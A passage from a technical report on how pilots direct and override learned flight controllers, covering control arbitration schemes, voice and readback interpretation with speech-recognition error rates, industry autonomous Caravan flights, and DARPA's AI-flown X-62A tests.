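which means that whenever α happens, β must follow within δ seconds. In their example, a controller tells a flight to descend, the crew reads the instruction back after 8 seconds, and surveillance shows the aircraft descending after 20. With δ set to 30 seconds for the descent, the crew has complied, and with δ set to 15 it hasn't. Another pattern, ¬α W β, forbids an action such as entering a runway before the clearance for it.

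The system checks whether people followed instructions and doesn't direct a learned policy. On real traffic, its F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 0.85, where a perfect detector scores 1. Errors in interpreting the radio calls or in the formulas could have lowered that score. The formulas gave the expected answer in all 1,495 synthetic situations.

The template menu must still state details that people leave out, such as whether "A before B" requires the aircraft to go to B at all, and whether the ten minutes start when the controller speaks or when the pilot presses the button. It would help if the display showed which parts of each instruction remain, so that the captain could cancel one without restarting the rest.

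The assistant needs a ranking for instructions it can't satisfy together, as it does for a safety filter's limits. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone planner that relaxes some of the task's goals when no route meets them all.

Luvini and colleagues' reconstruction of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which killed 71 people, shows why the ranking matters. In the final minute, a controller told one aircraft to descend while its collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. International procedures give the collision-avoidance system priority, so a formula consisting only of "descend when the controller tells you to" would have counted the correct response, climbing, as disobedience.

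## Whose command counts when pilot and learned controller both act?

A ranking can settle which of two instructions an assistant should follow, but sometimes the captain moves the stick while the learned controller is still flying, and both send commands to the same control surfaces. The rule that combines the two commands or picks one is called arbitration. Much of the evidence on how to design this rule comes from robot arms and small drones, and many of the people who flew in the experiments were novices.

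### Four ways to share the controls

The simplest rule is a switch that gives either the pilot or the learned controller full control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes one for an aircraft flown by a neural network. A safety pilot watches the flight and can switch the network out at any time. A monitor also switches control to the pilot automatically if the aircraft breaks a preset limit.

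A blend gives each side a share of every command:

*u* = α·*u*_pilot + (1 − α)·*u*_policy.

Here α is the pilot's share, between 0 and 1. At 0 the policy has full control and at 1 the pilot does, so a switch is a special case of a blend, as *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out. Guardrails used the same kind of formula, with a backup manoeuvre in place of the policy.

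The controller can also push on the stick. The pilot feels the push and can yield to it or resist, and the aircraft follows the stick's resulting position. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) applied this idea to a steering wheel in a driving simulator, with 48 participants. Suitable hardware also exists for aircraft. *Taming the Tilt* (2026) tested its controls for electric vertical take-off aircraft in a moving simulator with a force-feedback side stick.

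Finally, the controller can infer from the pilot's inputs where the pilot wants to go, and help the aircraft get there. This is the most ambitious scheme, because the help depends on how accurately the controller infers the destination.

More elaborate schemes don't always work better. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared shared control with a plain switch for people driving a remote robot and found similar outcomes.

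### Two safe turns, one collision

Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. The pilot steers 20° left and the policy steers 20° right. Either turn would miss it, but an equal blend gives

0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × 20° = 0°,

and the aircraft flies straight into the obstacle. Other weights don't help much. If the aircraft needs to turn at least 15° to miss, any pilot's share between 12.5% and 87.5% makes the turn too shallow. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, makes the general point that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Equal pushes on a stick would cancel out in the same way, although the pilot would at least feel the resistance and could push harder.

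One fix is to return control to the pilot whenever the two commands differ by more than a threshold. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, object that a large difference doesn't prove the pilot meant the command, which could be a slip. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting robot policies, gradually increases the person's share of control when the commands diverge, when the policy is uncertain, or when the person's input is large. In the example, this method would turn the aircraft left if the pilot's share grew quickly enough.

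Trautman traces the flaw to a controller that settles on one best path before considering the pilot's. The proposed repair is to optimise over the pilot's likely path and the aircraft's path together, while keeping several candidates open. Song and colleagues suggest generating several paths and blending the pilot's command with the one closest to the pilot's aim. They estimate that aim with Bayes' rule:

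*p*(*i* | *u*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*u* | *i*) · *p*(*i* | *c*),

where *i* is the pilot's intention, *u* the command and *c* the surroundings. Say the controller starts out 70% sure that the pilot will go right, and pilots steer the wrong way 10% of the time. After one command to the left, the probability that the pilot wants to go left rises from 30% to 79%. A second, independent command would raise it to 97%. So the pilot can overrule the controller's expectation, but it may take more than one input.

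### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier forms of robot assistance were blends of a person's input with a predicted action. Their own method first predicts the person's goal, then works out how to reach it, and finally sets the shares according to its confidence in the prediction. (They use α for the robot's share, the reverse of the formula above.)

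To predict the goal, the program calculates how much of a detour the path so far would be for each candidate. Suppose airports A and B are both 100 miles from where the aircraft started. After 40 miles of flight, A is 90 miles away and B is 62, so the detour is 30 miles for A and 2 miles for B. If each 10 miles of detour divides a goal's probability by *e* (about 2.7), and both airports were equally likely at first, B is about 94% likely.

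Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students use arm movements to make a robot grasp one of two objects. They varied whether the task was easy or hard and whether the robot initially predicted the right object. They also compared two kinds of help. Timid help increased with the robot's confidence in its prediction but never gave the robot full control, whereas aggressive help did so once confidence passed a threshold.

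Every participant was faster with aggressive help when the task was hard and the prediction was right, but timid help was faster when the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This threshold implies that a wrong prediction wastes about five times as much time as a right one saves (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25).

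Some participants followed the robot's movements without realising that they were no longer in control. This is harmless while the robot's prediction is right, but a pilot who doesn't know that the controller is flying is less likely to notice when the prediction is wrong. Other participants moved against the robot when it headed for the wrong object, which lowered its confidence in its prediction and gave them back control.

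Confidence is a questionable basis for giving a controller authority over an aircraft. In this study, confidence rose as the robot approached the predicted goal. A controller that followed the same rule would have the most authority just before landing, when the captain may suddenly have to abandon the approach because another aircraft is on the runway. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) also warns that users often lose authority when a robot is confident about their intentions.

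*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps the robot's share of the command at 80% so that the person always has some control. But if a policy with an 80% share steers 20° right, the pilot has to command 80° left to fly straight. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), which presents a method for legged robots, gives the robot 30% and cuts this to 10% as soon as the person moves the joystick. With the policy's share at 10%, a pilot steering 20° left against a policy steering 20° right would get 16° left. Nine of the ten participants preferred this arrangement to full manual control for long periods of work.

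### The closest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid averaging altogether. Their learned copilot estimates the total future reward, *Q*, of each available action. It discards the poor ones and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's. An action *a* is acceptable if

*Q*(*a*) − *Q*_min ≥ (1 − τ)(*Q*_max − *Q*_min),

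where *Q*_min and *Q*_max are the values of the worst and best actions, and τ is the tolerance. At τ = 1 every action is acceptable, so the pilot's command always goes through. At τ = 0 only the best action is.

In the obstacle example, suppose turning right is worth 10, turning left 9 and flying straight 0. With τ = 0.6, an action must be worth at least 4, so the copilot executes the pilot's left turn unchanged but would block flying straight. The copilot also uses the pilot's input to estimate *Q*, so it can learn what the pilot is trying to do without a list of possible goals.

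Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could not see the flags and landed successfully in under 3% of attempts on its own.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
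| Sometimes takes a wrong action | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers sideways but ignores gravity | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at completing the task. With the slow pilot, about half of the assisted attempts ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing.

Success also depended on which pilot the copilot had trained with. In another test, a copilot trained with the sideways-steering pilot succeeded 46% of the time with that pilot, but one trained with the slow pilot never succeeded with the sideways-steering pilot. Airline crews change from flight to flight, so a copilot fitted to one captain's habits might work poorly with the next.

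Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot, with τ set to 0.6. All of them landed more often and crashed less with its help. Human and copilot together also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too eager to stabilise the craft.

In the final test, four people flew a real quadrotor indoors and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew about. They did much better with the copilot than alone. Reddy and colleagues set τ to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the copilot never changed an active command. People pointed the camera and then let the copilot fly to the pad. This is good evidence for dividing a task between pilot and copilot, but it can't show whether correcting a pilot's commands is safe on a real aircraft, because control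 only switched between the two.

### Air-Guardian

Air-Guardian, a system from MIT, decides who flies by comparing where the pilot and a neural network direct their attention. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained the network to imitate expert flying. During a flight, the system works as follows:

1. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.
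2. A program calculates which parts of the image most affect the network's output, and finds the centre of these areas.
3. If this centre is further from the pilot's gaze than a set threshold, the network takes over. Otherwise the pilot flies.

The underlying formula can also produce mixtures of the two commands, but in the simulator one side or the other had full control.

Six people without training in the task flew a simulated fixed-wing aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46% to 23%. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the network was no better than a professional pilot, so the result is little guide to how much the network would help an airline crew.

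Six people also flew a real quadrotor towards a red camping chair, eight times each with and without the guardian. With it, the maximum speed was about 29% lower and the largest deviation from a straight line about 17% smaller. Yin and colleagues treat both as signs of lower risk. In part of this work, they estimated the pilot's attention with a network that imitated a pilot, rather than by tracking the pilot's eyes.

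Attention is a poor basis for deciding who has control when the pilot has information that the network lacks. The network's attention tends to centre on the goal. A captain who has just decided to divert will look towards the new destination, and the mismatch could give control to a network still flying to the old one. The system could also leave control with a pilot who looks at the right place but steers badly. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't fully guarantee safety unless it also checks the pilot's commands. MIT News reports feedback that a bar on the display might make it clearer when the guardian has taken control.

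### Asking before taking over

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in STAR-SKY, a flight simulation for testing how to divide control between people and AI. Participants flew a Rafale fighter on a mission with ground strikes, aerial refuelling and closed airspace. The experiment compared three conditions: no assistance, a simple autopilot that the pilot could switch on, and an AI that recommended taking over the altitude and heading. The pilot could accept or reject each recommendation.

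| Condition | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Pilot-selected autopilot | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI recommends taking over | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

These figures come from a preliminary study, and Paul and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. Participants flew the conditions twice in the same order, always ending with the AI, so practice may explain some of its advantage. Most of the improvement had already appeared when they flew with an ordinary autopilot, before they flew with the AI.

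Asking for consent keeps the pilot in charge, but it takes time. Paul and colleagues say STAR, the task-allocation system behind the simulation, may eventually let the AI take control directly when a person can't decide fast enough. The three conditions they tested did not include direct takeover.

### Taking over in the middle of a manoeuvre

Control can switch from the learned controller to the pilot halfway through a turn or descent, and the pilot then has to start from the aircraft's current bank angle, speed and descent rate. If a monitor triggers the switch because the aircraft has broken a limit, the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already in trouble.

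Neither Yin and colleagues nor Paul and colleagues report how long a takeover takes, which is an important gap in the evidence. Paul and colleagues do suggest adding warnings before control changes hands. The aircraft keeps descending while the pilot notices the problem, works out what the aircraft is doing and acts. At 3,000 feet per minute, it loses 150 feet during a three-second delay and 500 feet during a ten-second delay, on top of the roughly 155 feet it needs to level off at 0.25 g. The delay can therefore easily use more height than the pull-up.

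Handing over earlier would help. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) bases the handover on how much control capacity the aircraft has left after something goes wrong. In one of its designs, the pilot takes over from the autopilot. In the other, the pilot sets a parameter and an adaptive autopilot keeps flying, so the pilot doesn't have to take control in mid-manoeuvre. The handover tests were simulations with a mathematical model of a pilot, so they can't show how quickly a startled person would respond.

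Switching command between the policy and the pilot can disturb the aircraft. If the policy is steering 20° right to avoid an obstacle ahead and the pilot is steering 20° left, an instant switch changes the command by 40°. Fading from one to the other over two seconds is smoother, but after one second the command is 0°, straight at the obstacle. BlenDAgger also changes the shares of control gradually, so that the person has time to adjust. For an aircraft, a deliberate takeover should probably be faster than a routine handover, even if it is rougher.

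Designers also have to decide when the controller takes over again. In the switching scheme that *Sharing but Not Caring* tested, the robot resumed control whenever the person stopped giving input. A pilot who rolled away from traffic and relaxed their grip might find the aircraft turning back towards it. Reddy and colleagues had a related problem in Lunar Lander, where pressing no key could mean either "do nothing" or "help me", so they added a separate key for "do nothing". In a cockpit, the safer default is for the pilot to keep control until they press a button to re-engage the controller. The controller should then start from the aircraft's new position and the directives now in force.

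### Should the pilot always prevail?

*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes predictability and the pilot's final control design principles for single-pilot airliners. The case for final control is strongest when the pilot has information that the controller lacks. Reddy and colleagues' copilot couldn't determine where to land without the pilot's input, and better flying skill wouldn't have changed that. A pilot who is responsible for the flight also needs to know that a firm input will take effect without first having to confirm that it was intended.

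Correcting a pilot's inputs can help because people make mistakes, particularly in a hurry. The Lunar Lander and Air-Guardian results suggest that a learned controller can prevent many crashes by novices. People can also work around bad help to some extent. Aronson and Short (2024) found that participants deliberately changed how they steered when a robot assisted them, and could still pick up a cup when the assistance directed them towards the wrong goal. But this takes extra effort, and a pilot may have little attention to spare.

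*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) identifies another danger in letting the automation's authority depend on the situation. Unsafe assistance changes the aircraft's path, which can shift the limits meant to restrict that assistance. For example, a controller that gets more authority when the aircraft is off course could gain authority by steering badly.

On this evidence, the pilot's command should prevail by default, and the controller should correct only small, brief errors, such as a jolt of the stick. A large or sustained input should override the controller, and the disconnect button should work without any inference about what the pilot meant. A sudden, forceful movement may be a panicked mistake, but it may also be an attempt to avoid a collision.

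This rule would fail with a disoriented pilot who steadily steers towards the ground. A safety filter suits that case better than guessing what the pilot intends, because it acts on where the aircraft is going. Auto GCAS already works this way and still lets the pilot override it.

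## Can a pilot direct an aircraft by voice or in plain language?

Pilots can express much more in speech than with the stick, such as a deadline or a reason, but unlike stick inputs, spoken words must be interpreted by software before the aircraft can act on them. Software can already turn a clear instruction into a heading or an altitude. However, it transcribes a good deal of real radio traffic incorrectly, and some developers of autonomous aircraft still leave the radio to a person.

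### One instruction, five steps

Suppose a controller says "Caravan three charlie bravo, descend and maintain six thousand" to a Cessna Caravan with a learned assistant at the controls. The instruction passes through five steps:

1. **Sound to words.** A speech recogniser turns the audio into text. Static, an unfamiliar accent or two people transmitting at once can turn "six" into "five".
2. **Words to intent.** A program picks out the callsign (the name that identifies the aircraft on the radio), the command and the value. It may accept an instruction meant for another aircraft, or treat a question as an order.
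3. **Intent to a checked command.** The program sets an altitude target of 6,000 feet and compares it with the terrain, the current altitude and any limits in force. This would catch a target of 600 feet over mountains, but not 5,000 feet if the aircraft can safely fly there too.
4. **Readback.** The pilot or the software repeats the instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. The controller may miss one.
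5. **Execution.** The aircraft descends. A pilot may have entered the target without engaging the mode that uses it, as seven of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots did, and a learned policy may fail on a target outside its training.

Software that gives the readback should generate it from the altitude target, not from the transcript. Otherwise, if the recogniser correctly transcribes "six thousand" but the next program enters 5,000, the controller hears a correct readback from an aircraft that is about to descend too far.

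An instruction from the captain goes through much the same steps, except that it needs no callsign and the assistant reads it back to the captain.

### What a word error rate leaves out

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. Every word counts the same. Suppose the controller adds "altimeter two niner six five" to the Caravan's instruction, which makes 14 words. A transcript that changes "six thousand" to "five thousand" has one error, a rate of 7%, and the wrong altitude. A transcript that drops "and", writes "nine" for "niner" and adds an "uh" has a rate of 21% and gets everything important right.

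Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, trained a language model that takes audio directly. *ATCCaps* (2026) introduced a set of air traffic recordings and tested a version of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, already adapted to air traffic speech. *ASTRA* (2026) cites 2024 results for another adapted version of Whisper.

| Recordings | Word error rate | Source |
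|---|---|---|
| ATCOSIM, simulated controller speech | 1.18% | Chung |
| ATCOSIM | 1.19% (2024) | *ASTRA* |
| UWB-ATCC, real radio with Czech accents | 16.70% | Chung |
| UWB-ATCC | 20.02% | *ATCCaps* |
| ATCCaps | 14.85% | *ATCCaps* |
| ATCO2, real radio | 16.74% (2024) | *ASTRA* |

Speech recognisers now get almost every word right in simulated speech, but they still get roughly one word in six wrong on real radio. The best figures have barely changed since 2024, though the comparison is loose because the real recordings differ. Chung used a fairly small open model, and a stronger one may well do better.

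Six words in the Caravan's original instruction have to be right: "three", "charlie", "bravo", "descend", "six" and "thousand". If each word had an independent 16.7% chance of being wrong, all six would be right 0.833⁶ = 33% of the time. With a 1.18% chance, all six would be right 93% of the time, so about one instruction in 14 would still contain an error. Real errors cluster in bad recordings, so the share of correct instructions is probably higher than this calculation suggests. But *ATCCaps* found that the remaining errors often involved long callsigns and place names, which have to be right.

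Chung also left out utterances of fewer than four words, because they often carry little meaning and can distort the average. That is reasonable for measuring transcription, but it means the test excludes some of the most urgent instructions an aircraft can receive, such as "go around" and "stop".

A transcript with many errors can still be good enough to show what a pilot intends. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) transcribed radio calls at an airport without a control tower. Despite fairly large word error rates, its system was usually right about which aircraft was speaking and what the pilot intended to do. A program can work out a broad intention, such as a plan to land, from half a sentence, but it can't recover a missing digit in an altitude that way.

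### From the right words to the right command

Chung then tested how well the model labeled the callsign, command and value in written transcripts, so speech recognition errors could not affect the results. The model labeled all three correctly in 21 of 56 calls. Its F1 score was 0.955 for callsigns, but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values.

Chung attributes much of this to inconsistent labels. In one call, the model's answer of "one four knots" counted as an error because the reference answer was "at one four knots". Another reference answer contained a runway 143, which can't exist because runway numbers have two digits. The true success rate is therefore higher than 21 in 56, but nobody can tell how much higher without relabelling the data. A developer would need to know that before connecting such a model to an autopilot.

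Ordinary radio calls show why the task is hard. Merlin, a company in Boston, develops software that flies an aircraft and interprets its radio calls. For Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), written for the FAA, the company collected the calls from 12 test flights in Alaska. The aircraft was a Caravan whose callsign ended in "three charlie bravo". Among the calls were:

- **A correction that depends on an earlier call.** "Let's make it twenty left" evidently changed a previous turn. If the aircraft had already turned ten degrees left, from 200 to 190, the new heading could be 180 or 170.
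- **Questions with and without an order in them.** "Can you expedite your climb" asks for action. "Would you like to slow down twenty knots" offers a choice.
- **An instruction with an end condition.** A controller asked for a ten-degree turn until the aircraft was above some other traffic, so the software would have to keep track of the traffic as well as the heading.
- **One word with two meanings.** Controllers often began the aircraft's callsign with "November", which stands for the N at the start of every US registration. It was also the name of a taxiway.

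Most of the speech the software receives is meant for someone else. Merlin counted 4,102 utterances, of which 692 came from its own aircraft and 453 were addressed to it, leaving 2,957. If the software wrongly accepted 1% of those, it would act on about 30 stray calls. Only 37 of the 453 calls to the aircraft required a change of speed, altitude, heading or route. If the same share of the stray calls did, two or three of them would cause the aircraft to make such a change by mistake.

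One per cent would be a demanding target. *ATCCaps* also tested a model that judged whether a recording matched a given callsign. The model was right 89% of the time on the dataset's own recordings and 77% of the time on UWB-ATCC. A working system could do better by checking which aircraft are nearby.

### What a readback can catch

In one of Chung's examples, a controller tells "csa six bravo charlie" to contact another frequency, and the pilot repeats the frequency but shortens the callsign to "six bravo charlie". A program that required identical words would raise a false alarm. Chung's system extracts the callsign and the number from each message and compares those.

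Automated systems are still much less accurate than people at checking readbacks. Chung cites a study by Pilmannová in which people judged readbacks correctly 95.6% of the time and an automated system 59.9%. Another study, by Helmke, reported that its system detected more than 80% of errors. Both systems transcribed the speech before analysing the text, so transcription mistakes carried over into the analysis.

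An assistant with a pilot aboard could also use the readback as a check. The pilot already repeats the controller's instruction aloud, so the software receives every important value twice. It could act only when the two versions agree and ask the pilot when they don't. If each version had an independent 7% chance of an error, both would be wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and the software would act on a wrong value only if the two errors matched. About 13% of instructions would need a question. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a recogniser that confuses "five" and "nine" may do it twice, and a pilot who misheard the controller will repeat the wrong number clearly.

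### Who listens to air traffic control?

**On Merlin's Alaska flights, software interpreted controllers' spoken instructions so that the aircraft could comply with them.** A pilot answered the radio and dealt with instructions the software did not handle. The main screen showed a pop-up for each command, and a separate tablet showed a rolling transcript, so the pilot could see what the software had recognized. Merlin reports a lower workload for its pilots, based on video and the pilots' own impressions, but does not give a word error rate or the share of instructions the software interpreted correctly.

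The newer version also generates the replies, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026). It turns instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for the flight-control computer. In August 2026, Merlin (2026) announced that both components had passed the third stage of involvement, a software review by New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. Merlin and the regulator have agreed on what evidence would show that the language software is safe. The regulator has accepted the test evidence for the two components, which leaves them one stage short of final compliance, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Merlin's technology chief told Runway Girl Network that the initial approach is "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit", so a person will probably be there to correct the software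 for some time.

**Reliable Robotics uses a remote pilot.** In 2023, the company flew a Caravan for 12 minutes with nobody aboard. AOPA's *Reliable Robotics achieves uncrewed flight* describes how the remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, held down a button to talk through the aircraft's radio over a satellite link. She directed the aircraft by choosing from a menu, which included an option to fly another lap of the airport. Tommalieh therefore listened and interpreted, and the aircraft received an unambiguous command.

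In October 2026 the company began demonstrations at Albuquerque's international airport under a federal programme. Daleo (2026) calls the aircraft autonomous in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, while Ryan (2026) calls it remotely piloted in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*. Both descriptions fit a system that flies by itself while a person handles the radio.

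**Joby almost certainly also relies on a human to talk to air traffic control.** In September 2026, a Caravan with Joby's software flew 3,199 miles across the United States. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) reports that a safety pilot was aboard but made no control inputs, while people on the ground supervised from up to 2,323 miles away. A pilot can talk on the radio without touching the controls, so this doesn't show who dealt with air traffic control.

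The system's design suggests that the remote supervisor directs the aircraft. Joby Aviation acquired the technology from another company, Xwing, in 2024. Paul and Murphy (2024), in *Autonomous aircraft*, explain that Xwing's supervisor talks to controllers on the aircraft's behalf and sends the aircraft instructions, but has no stick or rudder pedals. A 2026 Joby job advertisement also makes the remote pilot responsible for complying with airspace clearances.

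A remote interpreter can understand "let's make it twenty left" but depends on a data link. If the link fails, Xwing's aircraft continues on its planned route or diverts, and the supervisor has to reach the controllers some other way. The controllers can then find out what the aircraft will do but can't easily change it. Delay is a smaller problem, though Merlin's crew in Alaska found a lag of one to three seconds on satellite phone calls awkward. Software aboard the aircraft receives the radio calls directly, so it avoids both problems.

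### Plans, code and formulas

Air traffic controllers mostly use a fixed vocabulary, but a captain talking to an assistant might phrase requests freely. Language models have made it much easier for software to handle free wording. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes how a model with no special training can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints for a drone, given only a description of the commands the drone accepts.

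Someone can inspect the resulting program before the drone moves. That is useful here because "at 20 m" could mean 20 metres up or 20 metres from the fence, and the waypoints show which meaning the model used.

Letting the model write unrestricted code takes longer and makes the code harder to check. TypeFly, one of the systems in the review, restricts the model to a small language with commands such as "take off", "move" and "rotate". This cut the time to write a program to under half a second, about a tenth of the time for unrestricted code. An airliner at 420 knots travels about 350 feet in half a second and 3,500 feet in five seconds.

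The model can translate instructions about order and timing into temporal-logic formulas. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) restricts the model to the logic's grammar, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) aims to translate fast enough for moving machines. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* adds a repair step when translating instructions for drones. But a grammatical formula can still have the wrong meaning. If the captain says "Stay out of C until you reach A" and the translator swaps the two letters, the formula is still grammatical but reverses the instruction.

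Other models turn camera images and words directly into movement, without an intermediate command. They can respond to requests that no menu covers, such as "land next to the red truck". But such a model may not represent 6,000 feet as a number, which leaves nothing to read back or compare with the terrain. A safety filter can still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, but it can't detect that the aircraft is at a different altitude from the one the captain asked for.

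The available success rates also favour precise instructions. The warehouse drone in *Logic-VLA*, which chose its movements directly from images and instructions, succeeded more often with formulas drawn as graphs than with the same formulas written as text. That test and Chung's measure different parts of the chain from spoken instruction to flown manoeuvre, and neither measures all of it. A developer could do so fairly easily in a simulator by playing recorded instructions and counting how often the aircraft ends up at the right altitude and heading.

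For an aircraft, it seems much better to have the language model select from commands that a conventional program can check. The model can still misinterpret an instruction, but the error then appears as a number on a display, where the pilot can see it.

### "Keep it high and get us down quickly"

Suppose an airliner is at 30,000 feet with a waypoint 105 nautical miles ahead, which it should cross at 10,000 feet. Its ground speed is 420 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. The captain says, "keep it high and get us down quickly". If the ground speed stays constant, this instruction has at least three reasonable readings.

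| Reading | Starts descending | Descent rate | Reaches 10,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay up as long as possible, then descend steeply | After 8.3 minutes | 3,000 feet per minute | After 15 minutes |
| Descend steeply straight away | Now | 3,000 feet per minute | After 6.7 minutes |
| Keep the speed high, at 480 knots | Now | About 1,520 feet per minute | After 13.1 minutes |

All three readings end at the same altitude, and a language model could write a valid program for each. But seven minutes from now, the aircraft would be at 30,000 feet under the first reading and already level at 10,000 feet under the second. If the captain wanted to stay above a storm, a program based on the second reading would fly the aircraft into it.

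Repeating the captain's own words would not settle which reading the captain meant. If the assistant instead said, "Leaving 30,000 now, level at 10,000 in seven minutes," a captain who meant the first reading would object at once. The assistant could also ask, "Start down now, or stay up for another eight minutes?" The answer would separate the first reading from the other two before the aircraft begins any maneuver. To separate those two, the assistant would also have to read back the speed and descent rate.

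Here the assistant should probably ask what the pilot means, since staying level for a few seconds would do almost no harm under any of the readings. If the cabin had lost pressure, waiting for an answer could be dangerous, so the assistant should start descending and tell the pilot what it is doing. To decide whether to ask or act, it could make a plan for each reading and compare what the plans require in the next minute. It shouldn't ask about every vague phrase, because pilots have little patience for an assistant that adds work when they are busy.

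### Speech or a panel?

Speech lets pilots keep their hands on the controls and their eyes on the instruments. It can also be faster than typing, since changing a destination can take minutes in a flight management system and a few seconds by voice. Speed matters when crews redirect an aircraft often. During the later Alaska flights, Merlin's crews changed the heading by voice or on the screen an average of 14 times per flight, mostly to get around clouds.

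A panel entry is exact, and no speech recogniser can mishear it. Unlike a spoken number, it stays in the display window, where the other pilot can check it. An open microphone also picks up conversation, such as "maybe we should descend", that isn't meant as an instruction. But panels can cause errors too. The original A320 panel displayed a descent angle of 3.2 degrees and a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute both as "-32", and the two would be much harder to confuse aloud.

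Voice commands and panel controls work well together. The captain could say "descend to six thousand", see 6,000 appear in the panel window, and press a button to accept it. This keeps most of the speed of speech and lets the captain catch an error before the aircraft acts on it. It suits altitudes, headings and routes, which can usually wait a second or two. An override can't wait, so the disconnect should remain a button that works whether or not the software has understood the pilot.

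## What have flights of AI-piloted fighters shown about human direction?

AI agents (software that chooses an aircraft's commands) first flew a full-size fighter in December 2022, and US test pilots have been able to disconnect them since then. In 2025 and 2026, other pilots sent orders to uncrewed jets from their own cockpits. However, the agents known to have been trained by machine learning took very few orders during a flight, and the uncrewed jets that took more orders may have been running conventional software.

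### From a simulator to a real dogfight

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that ACE started with the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, because pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before attempting more complicated missions. In the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The trials tested flying skill but not human direction, because every fight had the same goal.

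In December 2022, four ACE teams flew their agents on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later tested Guardrails. The teams had used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the agents to control the stick, rudder and throttle. One agent was a liquid time-constant network, a type of neural network, which its team trained and flew within six months, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DARPA's programme manager said the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations.

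The X-62A flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023 (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the dogfights as the first time AI had flown a real aircraft against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. The team made 21 test flights in all (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

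### How a pilot switches the AI off

The X-62A has two seats. A safety pilot sits in the back, a job for which only three people were qualified in 2022, and somebody else oversees the agent from the front. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes how they start a test:

1. The safety pilot flies to the right altitude and speed.
2. The person in front loads software that simulates the handling of a particular aircraft, and the pilot engages it. Even for tests of an F-16, the crew uses a simulated one, because real F-16s differ slightly from one another.
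3. The person in front loads an agent from a tablet.
4. Someone presses a button, and the agent starts flying.

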